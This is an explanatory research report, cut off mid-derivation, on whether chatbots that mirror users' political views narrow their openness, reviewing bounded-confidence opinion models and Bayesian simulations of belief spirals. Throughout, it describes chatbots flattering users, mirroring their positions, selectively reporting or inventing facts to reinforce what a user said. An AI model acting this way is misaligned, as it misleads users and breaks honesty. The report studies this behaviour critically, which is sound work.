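# Do chatbots that mirror a user's views create closed belief groups over repeated use?

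## What the question asks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. One worry is that sycophancy may close people off from views other than their own. This worry is based on bounded-confidence models, which are mathematical models in which people respond only to opinions fairly close to theirs. In these models, a population that starts with a wide spread of views often splits into groups that no longer influence one another. An agreeable chatbot could have a similar effect on real people if repeated conversations with it narrowed the range of opinions they respond to.

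Ruth, an invented user, thinks her city should cap rents. Every Sunday she discusses this with a chatbot, which mostly agrees with her. Her brother-in-law, a landlord, opposes all rent caps and has never changed her mind. Her colleague Tom, who would cap rents only for sitting tenants, changes her view a little. After they have lunch in January, she no longer supports capping rents in new buildings.

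For the answer to be yes, the Sunday chats would have to change how Ruth responds to people like Tom. In June he would make a case as good as January's, with their views as far apart as they were then, and her view wouldn't change at all. The chats would also have to be the cause, rather than a rent rise or an election campaign. Ruth might also want a stricter cap in June, or feel surer that she is right. A lot of the research measures these changes, but they wouldn't be enough, because she could still listen to Tom.

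Ruth is made up, but people do talk politics with chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it how he usually votes and on which issue he leans left. He also calls it "just kind of a people pleaser". Yet in that conversation ChatGPT refused to tell him how to vote. It also left gaps in one candidate's record on immigration, where a more agreeable chatbot might have filled in the party's usual position. We therefore need to measure how much chatbots agree with their users.

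Even a small effect per person could matter, given how many people use these systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of them probably don't do what Ruth does, but her habit isn't rare. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. More people use chatbots for politics in general. In a September 2025 poll, Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, 14% of US adults said they used chatbots for information about politics several times a week, another 10% said once a week, and 53% said never.

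### Opinions as points on a line

Modelers measure how close Tom's view is to Ruth's on an *opinion scale*, a line on which each person's view of one issue is a point. In this example, the scale runs from 0 (no limits on rent) to 1 (a strict cap on every home), with Ruth at 0.70, Tom at 0.50 and the landlord at 0.10. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field, that the European Social Survey uses a similar scale when it asks people to place themselves between 0 and 10 on whether European unification has gone too far or should go further.

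The *confidence bound*, written ε, is the largest distance between two opinions at which one can still influence the other. If Ruth's bound is 0.25, she responds to opinions between 0.45 and 0.95, a range that includes Tom's opinion but not the landlord's. Psychologists can't observe a person's confidence bound directly, so they ask about a related measure, the *latitude of acceptance*, which is the range of positions a person finds acceptable. They can also show people opinions at various distances from their own and record how far each person's opinion moves. The resulting curve is an *influence-response function*. If bounded confidence is right, the curve should drop to zero, or nearly zero, beyond some distance.

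A *belief enclave* is a group, possibly as small as one user and a chatbot, whose opinion no longer responds to opinions outside it. The term is close to the more familiar "echo chamber" but stricter in one respect. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026), a simulation study, defines an echo chamber by segregation, homogeneity and reinforcement. People can meet all three conditions and still change their minds when an outsider makes a good argument. To count as enclaves, the study's echo chambers would also have to withstand that kind of disturbance, and the study leaves how well they would do so as something to test.

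### What the chatbot does

In this report, *sycophancy* means a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the matter warrants. Researchers have not settled on one definition. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular one is a preference for answers that match the user's beliefs over answers that are true. This is easy to apply when the truth can be checked, as when a model agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025). It is harder to apply to rent control, where people disagree partly about whether tenants' security or owners' freedom matters more, a question with no verifiably correct answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving truth out of its working definition and counting any active affirmation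 of the user's views and reasoning.

The part of sycophancy that bears most on Ruth is *mirroring*, in which the chatbot takes up the position the user has stated or implied. Mirroring is different from flattery, since a chatbot could call Ruth's question brilliant and then argue against rent caps, or argue for them without praising her. Mirroring can also be hard to spot. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) separates agreement from what it calls perspective sycophancy, where a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint in how it frames information. Its example is a news article summary written from the liberal or conservative angle that suits the reader, without openly endorsing the reader's politics. Ruth might ask only for "the latest on rents" and get a selection of facts that favors her own opinion.

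The most commonly suspected cause of mirroring is *engagement tuning*, which means training or adjusting a chatbot on signals of user approval or continued use. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to work from 2022 that attributed the problem to training on human ratings, since a model can learn to win approval without learning to be right. The cause makes little difference to Ruth, because a chatbot that mirrored her for some other reason would affect her in the same way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to fix the problem. A *default chatbot*, one as released or with no instruction about agreement, may also behave quite differently from one that an experimenter has told to agree with everything. Evidence about chatbots told to agree shows what mirroring can do to people, but not whether ordinary users get much of it.

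*Selective exposure*, an older and related idea, is choosing sources that agree with what one already believes, as when a reader buys the newspaper that matches her politics. She generally knows which paper she has bought. A mirroring chatbot adapts to her once she reveals her view, so she doesn't have to choose a source that agrees with her. Both can happen together. Ruth may prefer the chatbot to Tom because it agrees with her, and if she skips lunch with him to use it, she hears less from him even though she is just as willing to be persuaded by him.

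### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of chatbots and opinion report that users became "more extreme", "more certain", "more polarized" or "more entrenched". These terms can refer to at least four different changes in a person.

- **Position** is where the person stands on the scale. Ruth is at 0.70.
- **Extremity** is the distance from the middle of the scale. Ruth's is 0.20. If she changed sides and went to 0.30, her position would change a great deal and her extremity not at all.
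- **Certainty** is how sure she says she is of her opinion, whatever that opinion is.
- **Openness**, for want of a better word, is the range of opinions that can still move her. The confidence bound describes it in the models, and the latitude of acceptance is its measurable counterpart.

Suppose Ruth rates her certainty at 60 out of 100 in January and 85 in June, while her position stays at 0.70. She may also have become less open, but that doesn't follow from her being more certain. Starnini and colleagues mention models in which an opinion is a spread of probability over the whole scale instead of a single point, so a narrow spread can naturally represent a person who is sure. In simple versions of these models, a surer person takes a smaller step toward every opinion she meets, near or far. After lunch with Tom, Ruth might move half as far as she would have in January, but she would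 still move. Under bounded confidence, by contrast, she wouldn't move at all toward an opinion beyond some distance from her own.

In the opposite case, Ruth's view moves from 0.70 to 0.80 and her bound stays at 0.25. She has become more extreme but no less open, since she still responds to any opinion within 0.25 of her own. But that range now starts at 0.55, so it no longer includes Tom, at 0.50. He would notice only that Ruth had stopped responding to him. His failure to persuade her looks the same whether her bound shrank or her view moved away from his. To tell which happened, researchers need to test her with opinions at known distances from her current view.

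The effect of holding an extreme opinion can also be mistaken for a narrower bound. Starnini and colleagues describe a "polarity effect", in which people with more extreme opinions change them less, however near or far the message is from their own view. If Ruth hardly reacts to anyone once she has reached 0.95, her extreme opinion may be enough to explain it, even if her bound hasn't narrowed.

At least some researchers measure some of these outcomes separately. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues that recorded extremity and certainty as separate results of a chat about gun control. Neither result alone shows how far an opinion could be from the participants' own and still influence them afterwards.

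### The hypothesis, link by link

The claim that mirroring chatbots create closed belief groups is really a chain of smaller claims:

1. Chatbots mirror their users.
2. Mirroring changes users.
3. The change includes a narrower latitude of acceptance.
4. The effect accumulates over repeated use.
5. Users end up in separate groups.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, and each needs different evidence. Evidence that a chatbot flatters people, for example, doesn't establish how the flattery affects them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) grants that past research gives grounds to worry about sycophantic AI as "a scalable, individualized source of confirmatory feedback", but concludes that its own evidence "should assuage such worries".

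Audits test the first link. An auditor asks a chatbot the same question with and without information about the user's views, then compares the answers. Agreement can be high without any user's opinion changing, so a high rate is not evidence about the other four links.

The second link needs experiments that randomly assign people to talk to either an agreeable chatbot or a neutral or challenging one. Testing is needed because theory offers less help than one might expect. Opinion models most commonly assume assimilation, in which people move toward the opinions they hear. If Ruth is at 0.70 and the chatbot also expresses 0.70, assimilation leaves her where she is. Starnini and colleagues note that of the three basic mechanisms they compare, only "directional updating" allows an echo of a person's own view to push her further. Under this mechanism, any message in favor of rent caps makes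 a person more favorable, even if it only repeats her own view.

Ruth's position could shift in other ways. She may exaggerate when she types, claiming 0.80 while privately holding 0.70, and then the chatbot's echo is higher than her actual view and can draw it upward. Or the chatbot may add facts and arguments she hadn't thought of. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries particularly about which material the chatbot selects, and told NPR that a user can "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". His prediction is about certainty, so it could hold even if Ruth's position never changed.

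The third link connects chatbots to bounded confidence through the hypothesis that chatting with them shrinks a person's bound. In the standard models, the bound is usually a fixed trait, wide for some people and narrow for others, and talking to others changes only people's opinions. The most direct evidence would come from measuring an influence-response function before and after a period of chatting, with a comparison group that chatted with something less agreeable. Tests of whether people ignore distant opinions at all come first, because if they don't, they have no bound that could shrink.

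Trials that last weeks and records of real use are the useful evidence on whether effects accumulate. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by fifty would be a mistake, because the effect might fade within days or Ruth might get bored of agreement. She also has only 0.30 of the scale left above her, and if the polarity effect holds, each step should be smaller than the last. However, small effects that persist could add up to more than any single session would suggest. Records of real use cover longer periods than most trials can, but nobody assigned those users to their chatbots at random, so people who were already closing themselves off may be the ones who chat most.

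Researchers can also run formal models for any number of rounds. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier models of how a sycophantic chatbot amplifies a user's beliefs leave out all other outside influences. This is a serious omission for the question about Ruth, because a model that includes no one like Tom can show her beliefs drifting but can't show her ceasing to respond to him.

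The last link concerns a whole population. The evidence on it comes mostly from formal models, along with field experiments on ranked feeds (social media streams that an algorithm orders for each user), in which researchers have changed what large numbers of people see. Groups can separate without the third link, since people whose bounds stay fixed stop responding to each other once they have moved far enough apart. Such separation overlaps with *polarization*, the growth in distance between people who began on different sides (*depolarization* is the reverse). But polarization alone doesn't make an enclave, because two camps can drift apart and still respond to each other.

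The other complication is that a mirrored user may not end up in a group at all. In bounded-confidence models, groups form because their members pull one another together. Ruth's chatbot gives her back 0.70 and a stranger's gives him back 0.62, but neither conversation draws the two strangers toward each other. If mirroring works as feared and nothing else intervenes, the result might be many enclaves of one person each, which is a different social problem from two hostile camps.

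## Models of how opinions cluster among people

Early mathematical models of opinion couldn't produce lasting disagreement. If people keep averaging their opinions with those of their acquaintances, and chains of acquaintances connect everyone, they all come to agree. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, trace the problem to Robert Abelson, a psychologist who proved a version of this result in 1964 and wondered what a modeler would have to assume to get two lasting camps. Giving distant opinions less weight didn't help, because even a small weight brings opinions together if people meet often enough.

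Bounded confidence models explain how separate opinion groups can persist by having people give zero weight to opinions too far from their own. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues simulate 100 people whose opinions start at random points between 0 and 1. In one run, each person keeps a permanent link to everyone who started within 0.15 of them, and all 100 reach consensus. In the other, links depend on current opinions, so two people who end up more than 0.15 apart lose contact, and the population settles into several groups.

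### The two standard models

In 2002, Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, explored a version in which everyone hears everyone else at once, as in a meeting. Each person moves to the average of all opinions within ε of their own, counting their own. If xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, the rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

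Two years earlier, Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, had people meet in random pairs instead. (Gérard Weisbuch was one of the colleagues, and modelers usually call this the Deffuant-Weisbuch model.) If the two opinions differ by less than ε, each person moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the distance between them:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ · [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

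xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ · [xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

If two people's opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes. Otherwise, each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap. This fraction lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the two meet halfway. With ε = 0.25 and μ = 0.1, one lunch takes Ruth from 0.70 to 0.68 and Tom from 0.50 to 0.52. Ruth and the landlord, whose opinion is 0.10, don't influence each other, however often they have lunch. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), a survey of both models, reports that μ mainly changes how long a population takes to settle.

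Five neighbors with opinions at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on the rent scale illustrate the effect of ε in the Hegselmann-Krause model. With ε = 0.25, the first two hear only each other and move to 0.15, while the last two move to 0.85. The middle neighbor stays at 0.5 because the nearest other opinion is 0.3 away. Adjacent groups are then 0.35 apart, which is more than ε, so no one's opinion changes again.

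With ε = 0.45, the first neighbor also hears the middle one and moves to (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.27. The five then reach consensus in three steps:

| Step | 1st neighbor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

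The neighbors at the two ends don't hear each other until the third step. The middle neighbor brings them together without changing her own opinion. If she moved away before the start, the other four would settle permanently at 0.15 and 0.85. A population can therefore split because it lost its moderates, even though nobody's bound has changed.

In larger populations the splitting starts at the ends of the scale. Hegselmann and Krause explain that people near 0 or 1 hear opinions on only one side of their own, so they move inward. Opinions pile up a little way in from each end, and the piles attract people from the middle. Eventually a gap wider than ε opens between them. The split is then permanent, because nobody is left in between through whom the two sides could influence each other indirectly. In three runs that started from the same 625 random opinions, ε = 0.01 left 38 different opinions,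 ε = 0.15 left two camps and ε = 0.25 led to consensus.

### How many groups form

For a population that starts out spread evenly over the scale, Deffuant and colleagues give a rule of thumb of about 1/(2ε) groups, rounded down. Each group draws in the people within ε on either side of it, so it takes up a stretch 2ε wide, and a scale of length 1 has room for 1/(2ε) of them. For ε = 0.2, 1/(2ε) is 2.5, so the rule gives two groups.

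The rule is rough even under the conditions it was made for, and it works less well for the Hegselmann-Krause model. It gives 50 groups at ε = 0.01, three at 0.15 and two at 0.25, while the model produces 38, two and one. The two models also need different bounds for consensus. In Lorenz's calculations, the central group splits in two when ε falls below about 0.27 in the pairwise model, but only below about 0.19 in the Hegselmann-Krause model. An earlier calculation put the second figure at 0.22, and Lorenz suspects this is partly because it divided the scale into 1,000 intervals instead of 1,001. Consensus also returns at some bounds below 0.19, but takes a very long time to form.

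Deciding what counts as a group is also difficult. The pairwise model tends to leave a few isolated people near 0 and 1, and Deffuant and colleagues excluded these "wings" from their count. Lorenz found that small groups also form between the large ones, and that they are a feature of the model rather than a result of small samples.

The rule's biggest limitation is probably its assumption that opinions start out evenly spread, since real opinions rarely are. The five neighbors' opinions were uneven, and at an openness of ε = 0.25 they formed three groups where the rule predicts two. A researcher who finds two groups in a survey therefore can't use the rule to infer how open the people in them are.

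### Bounds that differ and bounds that change

A fixed ε can't represent a user who becomes less open over time. Deffuant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no reason to assume everyone is equally open, but they kept ε constant for simplicity. Later researchers first gave people different bounds, then let those bounds change.

A few open people can bring two camps together. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, 2008) reports a simulation of 192 people with a bound of 0.2 and eight with a bound of 0.4. Two camps formed, near 0.35 and 0.75, and looked stable for a while. The eight moved between the camps and gradually pulled them together, until they were within 0.2 of each other and merged.

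People with narrow bounds can still influence others who listen to them. If the five neighbors all have a bound of 0.45 except the one at 0.9, whose bound is only 0.05, she ignores everyone at first. The others still count her opinion in their averages, which draws them upward each round. All five end up at about 0.87, instead of 0.5 as before. Lorenz describes this drift toward closed-minded people as a general feature of models with mixed bounds. If chatbots did narrow some people's bounds, those people might pull their more open friends toward their views rather than end up isolated.

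Hegselmann and Krause also discuss a model of "hardening", with no bound, in which people give others' opinions less and less weight over time. Suppose Tom never budges from 0.50 and Ruth, from their second lunch on, gives his opinion a weight of 1/t at lunch number t. She still approaches 0.50, even though the weight shrinks toward zero. If the weight is 1/t² instead, she covers only half the distance and stops near 0.60. So whether hardening prevents agreement depends on how fast it happens, and a single before-and-after measurement wouldn't reveal that speed.

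Weisbuch and colleagues let the bound itself change. They treat it as a person's uncertainty, which she estimates from how spread out the opinions she has heard are. After each meeting with someone inside her bound, she updates a variance v:

v(t) = α · v(t−1) + α(1−α) · [x(t−1) − x′(t−1)]²

Here x is her opinion, x′ is the other person's, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her existing opinion. In the simplest case, her bound is the square root of v.

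If a friend just repeats Ruth's own opinion to her, the second term is zero, and each conversation multiplies her bound by √α. With α = 0.7, a value from one of the paper's simulations, her bound falls from 0.25 to 0.21 after one conversation and to 0.175 after two. Tom, who is 0.20 away, can then no longer influence her, although her position hasn't changed. This result fits the worry about mirroring, but two things weaken its support for that worry. First, talking to Tom instead would also narrow her bound, from 0.25 to about 0.23. In this simplest case the bound can only shrink, because Ruth learns only from opinions already inside it, so mirroring speeds up a narrowing that would happen anyway. Second, the speed depends on α, which is assumed here, not measured. With α = 0.98, it would take 23 echoing conversations to put Tom out of range.

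Shrinking bounds also change what the final groups look like. Weisbuch and colleagues started 1,000 people with a bound of 0.5, wide enough for consensus if it had stayed fixed. With α = 0.7, most of them ended up in two groups, at 0.42 and 0.60. The groups had been moving toward each other, but their members' bounds became too narrow before they could merge. In a survey, these people would look like moderates who nearly agree, although the two groups no longer influenced each other.

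### The relative agreement model

The best-known model with a changing bound is the relative agreement model, which Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, introduced to study how extreme minorities win people over. Each person has an opinion x and an uncertainty u, and so covers a segment of the scale from x − u to x + u. How strongly person i influences person j depends on h, the length of the overlap between their segments:

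relative agreement = h / uᵢ − 1

If the relative agreement is positive, j's opinion moves toward i's by μ times the relative agreement times the distance between their opinions, and j's uncertainty moves toward i's in the same way. Otherwise, i has no influence on j. Because the formula divides by i's uncertainty, uᵢ, people who are sure of themselves have more influence, and they also make others surer.

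In one example, μ is 0.5 and Ruth has an opinion of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.25. Her friend Clara has the same opinion, but with an uncertainty of only 0.05. Clara's whole segment lies inside Ruth's, so the overlap h is 0.10 and the relative agreement is 1. Ruth's opinion doesn't change, because it already matches Clara's, but her uncertainty drops to 0.15. Before she talked to Clara, Tom (at 0.50, with an uncertainty of 0.25) would have moved her opinion by 0.02. Now their segments overlap by only 0.20, which is less than his uncertainty, so he can't move her at all. Ruth now has more influence on Tom than she did before.

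If Clara had been less sure than Ruth, the same conversation would have made Ruth slightly more open. So in this model Ruth becomes less open because Clara is sure, and agreement alone isn't enough. In the variance model, by contrast, hearing her own view echoed narrows Ruth's bound however sure the friend sounds. An experiment could tell the two models apart by varying agreement and confidence separately.

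The two models also produce different results when some people hold extreme views. Deffuant and colleagues added small groups of very certain people at both ends of the scale. In one run of the relative agreement model, where everyone else started out very uncertain, nearly all of them joined one extreme or the other. This almost never happened in the variance model with the same kind of population, because people's bounds shrank so quickly that the extremists were soon too far away to influence them.

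Bounds that adapt over time don't always produce stable groups either. Holland, Saynor and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based dynamics of criminal propensity*, mention earlier work in which such bounds kept opinions oscillating.

### Choosing whom one meets

In the models so far, anyone could meet anyone else. But Deffuant and colleagues justified their threshold by writing that people with distant opinions "do not even bother to discuss". Read literally, this describes selective exposure, in which Ruth skips lunch with the landlord. The threshold could also mean that they have lunch and her opinion doesn't change. The equations are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether Ruth is still open to persuasion.

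If the five neighbors all have a bound of 0.45 but read about the rent cap only in a feed that hides every opinion more than 0.25 from their own, they settle at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, just as they did when their bounds were 0.25. The arithmetic is the same whether an algorithm hides the distant opinions or the neighbors avoid them by choice. Once the feed is switched off, though, the neighbors with a bound of 0.45 reach consensus in three more steps, while neighbors with a true bound of 0.25 would stay where they are. Only the neighbors with the lower bound have formed belief enclaves.

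A milder algorithm might show people opinions close to their own more often without hiding the distant ones. In the pairwise model, this lets people with similar opinions form tight groups before they meet others whose opinions are further away but still within their bound, ε. Some of those groups may end up more than ε apart, so a population that would otherwise have agreed can split.

Algorithms can also favor popular people instead of similar ones. In *Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics*, De Bruyn and Rocha (2026) simulated networks of about 1,000 users, each with about ten friends and a bound that stayed fixed throughout the run. Users occasionally met someone who wasn't a friend. When the program picked that person at random from the whole platform, fewer groups formed, and a small share of such meetings was enough for most of the effect.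 When it favored users who were already popular, and some of them occasionally went viral, the effect weakened or reversed, and two camps could persist at bounds where the population would otherwise have reached consensus. The popular users drew others toward their own opinions, and anyone out of their range, or closer to another popular user, could end up in a separate camp.

The effect of personalization in such models also depends on how they assume people influence each other. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, report that filter bubbles "lead to completely different conclusions" under different assumptions. If people change their minds by exchanging arguments, those who meet only like-minded people keep collecting new arguments for their own side and can become more extreme, so personalization does harm.

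In some models, distant opinions push people away. Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, built one from social judgment theory in psychology. A person moves toward opinions inside their latitude of acceptance and away from those inside a more distant latitude of rejection, and doesn't react to those in between. When the zone in between was narrow and people accepted few opinions, the simulated population moved to the two ends of the scale. A feed that hid distant opinions from these simulated people would remove the push and might keep them more moderate. Banisch and Shamon note, however, that researchers dispute whether this kind of repulsion matters much in real life.

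### Soft thresholds and noise

In the standard models, people ignore every opinion that differs from their own by more than ε. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic. They simulated 1,000 people under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, but gave each opinion beyond ε a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting anyway. Groups still formed at first, but they later merged, and the population reached consensus even when ε was very small.

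This small chance applies to every pair of people in every round, so with 1,000 people, someone in a small group would take in close to one distant opinion per round. That opinion carries little weight because the person averages it with the opinions of their whole group, but it still pulls the groups together, and nothing in the model pushes them apart.

They found that populations also came to agree when they removed the threshold and let the chance of influence fall smoothly with distance. Some of these populations took a long time to agree, about 30,000 rounds on average in one set of 20 runs. Influence also fades gradually in the relative agreement model, but separate groups survive there because influence reaches zero at some distance.

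Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues then found that a different kind of randomness brings the groups back. In each round, every person had a 10% chance of having their opinion replaced by a random point on the scale. Groups lasted even though people were sometimes influenced by distant opinions, and they also formed in populations that started in complete agreement. Each group kept losing members to random replacement and gaining others whose new opinions were close to the group's. When the chance of replacement was 50%, the groups disappeared.

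This effect depends on the kind of noise. Small random shifts in people's opinions, which may be closer to how someone's view of rent caps wavers from week to week, instead make whole groups wander along the scale until they come close enough to merge. Replacement by a random opinion better describes turnover, as when employees leave a company and new ones arrive, and can explain why a company always has two factions. But at a 10% chance of replacement per round, the average person keeps an opinion for only about ten rounds, so the factions last while their members come and go. This is very different from Ruth holding the same view for years and no longer listening to Tom.

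For someone like Ruth, how long consensus takes may matter more than whether it is eventually reached. A round in these models doesn't correspond to a day or a week, but if two groups needed around 30,000 conversations to merge, they would stay separate for their members' lifetimes. A bound that occasionally lets a distant opinion through could therefore look closed in any feasible study.

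## Models in which one partner is an agreeable chatbot

A chatbot that perfectly mirrors its user has no effect in the standard pairwise model. If the user's opinion is x and the chatbot expresses an opinion c, the user moves by

μ · (c − x)

If the chatbot mirrors the user perfectly, c equals x, so the user's view doesn't change. The standard models also keep the bound ε fixed. However many Sundays Ruth spends chatting with it, Tom will still influence her as much as he did in January.

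In the Hegselmann-Krause model, a chatbot that mirrors its user has a small effect. If it repeats Ruth's opinion, that opinion effectively counts twice in the average. She would move from 0.70 to 0.60 if she heard only Tom, but she moves to about 0.63 if she also hears the chatbot. She keeps moving in later rounds, so the chatbot only slows her down.

Mirroring therefore needs some further mechanism before it can produce an enclave.

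### Three ways to lose touch with a friend

The next three cases use made-up numbers. Ben, another invented user, is at 0.30 on the rent scale. He also knows Tom, who is at 0.50 and, for simplicity, never changes his mind. Ben's bound is 0.25 and his μ is 0.5, so each conversation with Tom halves the distance between them.

Suppose first that the chatbot mirrors Ben perfectly and replaces nine in ten of his conversations. Three conversations with Tom would have taken him to 0.40, 0.45 and then 0.475. He still gets that far, but it now takes thirty conversations, and Tom may not stay at 0.50 for that long. If Tom's opinion rose by 0.01 between one conversation and the next, and Ben's first nine were with the chatbot, Tom would be at 0.59 when they talked, which is out of Ben's range. If they had talked every time, Ben would have kept up with him. In the chatbot case, Ben has lost touch with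 Tom without becoming less open. His bound is still 0.25, so anyone else at 0.50 could still move him.

Now suppose that each chat also shrinks Ben's bound by 5%. After four chats the bound is 0.204, just wide enough to include Tom, and after five it is about 0.193, which excludes him. Ben's opinion is still 0.30, so a survey of his opinion alone would show no change. The variance rule of Weisbuch and colleagues gives almost exactly this 5% rate for a perfect mirror when α is 0.9.

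The order of Ben's conversations determines whether Tom stays within his bound. Suppose Ben talks to Tom once for every nine chats with the chatbot, and talking to Tom doesn't affect his bound. If the nine chats come first, Tom falls outside the bound at the fifth. If Tom comes first, Ben moves to 0.40, and after nine chats his bound is 0.158, still wider than the remaining distance of 0.10. From then on, the distance halves at each meeting while the bound falls by only 37% between meetings, so Tom always stays within it. But after 27 chats the bound is about 0.06, so Ben ignores almost everyone except Tom, with whom he nearly agrees.

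In the last case, Ben's bound stays at 0.25, but the chatbot always answers 0.05 further from Tom than Ben stands, perhaps because Ben exaggerates when he types or because the chatbot adds arguments he hadn't thought of. Each chat moves Ben down by 0.025. After two chats he is at 0.25, with Tom exactly at the edge of his range, and after three he is at 0.225 and Tom is out of range. Regular conversations with Tom could prevent this. If Ben saw Tom first and then had four chats between meetings, he would swing between 0.30 and 0.40 indefinitely. With nine chats between meetings, Tom would be out of range before they met again.

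Ben can stop responding to Tom in all three cases, but only the shrinking bound makes him less open. So far, it is just an assumption that the bound shrinks, and the question is whether there is any good reason to expect agreement to shrink it.

### A rational user who spirals

The best-known models of sycophancy have no confidence bound. They represent a user's belief as a probability that changes with the chatbot's replies. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain reports of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. They modeled the user as an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and has no bias toward her own views.

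The belief concerns a fact that is either true or false. Their example is whether vaccines are safe. For Ruth, it could be whether rent caps slow down building. Suppose that they do, and that she starts out at 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. Ruth states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that caps don't slow building, she says so 60% of the time.
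2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion Ruth just stated, and makes one up if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. Ruth updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

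Each report multiplies Ruth's odds for the side it supports by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. One report that caps don't slow building takes her from 50% to 60% on that view, and a second takes her to 69%. Once these reports outnumber opposing ones by twelve, she is more than 99% sure. The chatbot's replies make her more likely to repeat whatever she said before, and it then agrees with that too, all without aiming to convince her of anything.

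Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an honest chatbot (π = 0), significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and happened in half the conversations at π = 1. They use 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of π for real chatbots. They also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also led some users to believe the falsehood, but at every π above zero it misled fewer of them than the sycophantic chatbot did, so part of the sycophantic chatbot's effect came from agreeing with the user.

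Users who started with identical beliefs often became nearly certain of opposite things. In a survey they would look like two camps, although they had never spoken to one another.

In the simulations, preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true facts to report. When Ruth says that caps don't slow building, an honest chatbot reports a fact that supports her view 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that can only report true facts does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), because it needs only one of its two facts to support her. Most of the facts it shows Ruth therefore support her mistaken view, even though they are all true.

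The other remedy was to warn the user. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it replies sycophantically (π), so she has to infer π and the fact together. Spirals became much rarer, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. They declined from about π = 0.6 upwards, because a chatbot that agrees nearly all the time is easy to detect. The user then discounts its replies, and her belief stays close to 50%.

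Combining the remedies didn't solve the problem either. For an informed user, the chatbot that reported only true facts was more harmful than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective reporting of true facts is harder to detect than made-up claims.

They present the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong. A stubborn person who hardly updates on anything a chatbot tells her would resist it better, and so might someone who also reads the local paper, since the simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot. But real users may be vulnerable in ways the simulation leaves out. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separates four kinds of influence in a conversation, including the effect of the user's earlier messages on her later ones. Ruth might come to believe something partly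 by typing it every Sunday.

Suppose a user who is already 99% sure meets Tom, and he brings one ordinary fact on the other side. Her odds fall by a factor of 1.5, just as they would have at the start, but this takes her only from 99% to about 98.5%, whereas it would have taken her from 50% to 40%. Twelve such facts in a row would bring her back to 50%, although Tom might well conclude after the first that she had stopped listening. The distance between their views doesn't affect how she responds to his facts. The model therefore predicts higher certainty but not a narrower bound.

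### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar prediction with a different model. They treat sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user were right.

Suppose Ruth is considering several hypotheses and gives each one, h, a probability p(h). She picks one in proportion to these probabilities, calls it h\*, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then generates an example d from p(d | h\*), the distribution that would hold if h\* were true. Ruth takes d for an example from the real world and applies Bayes' rule:

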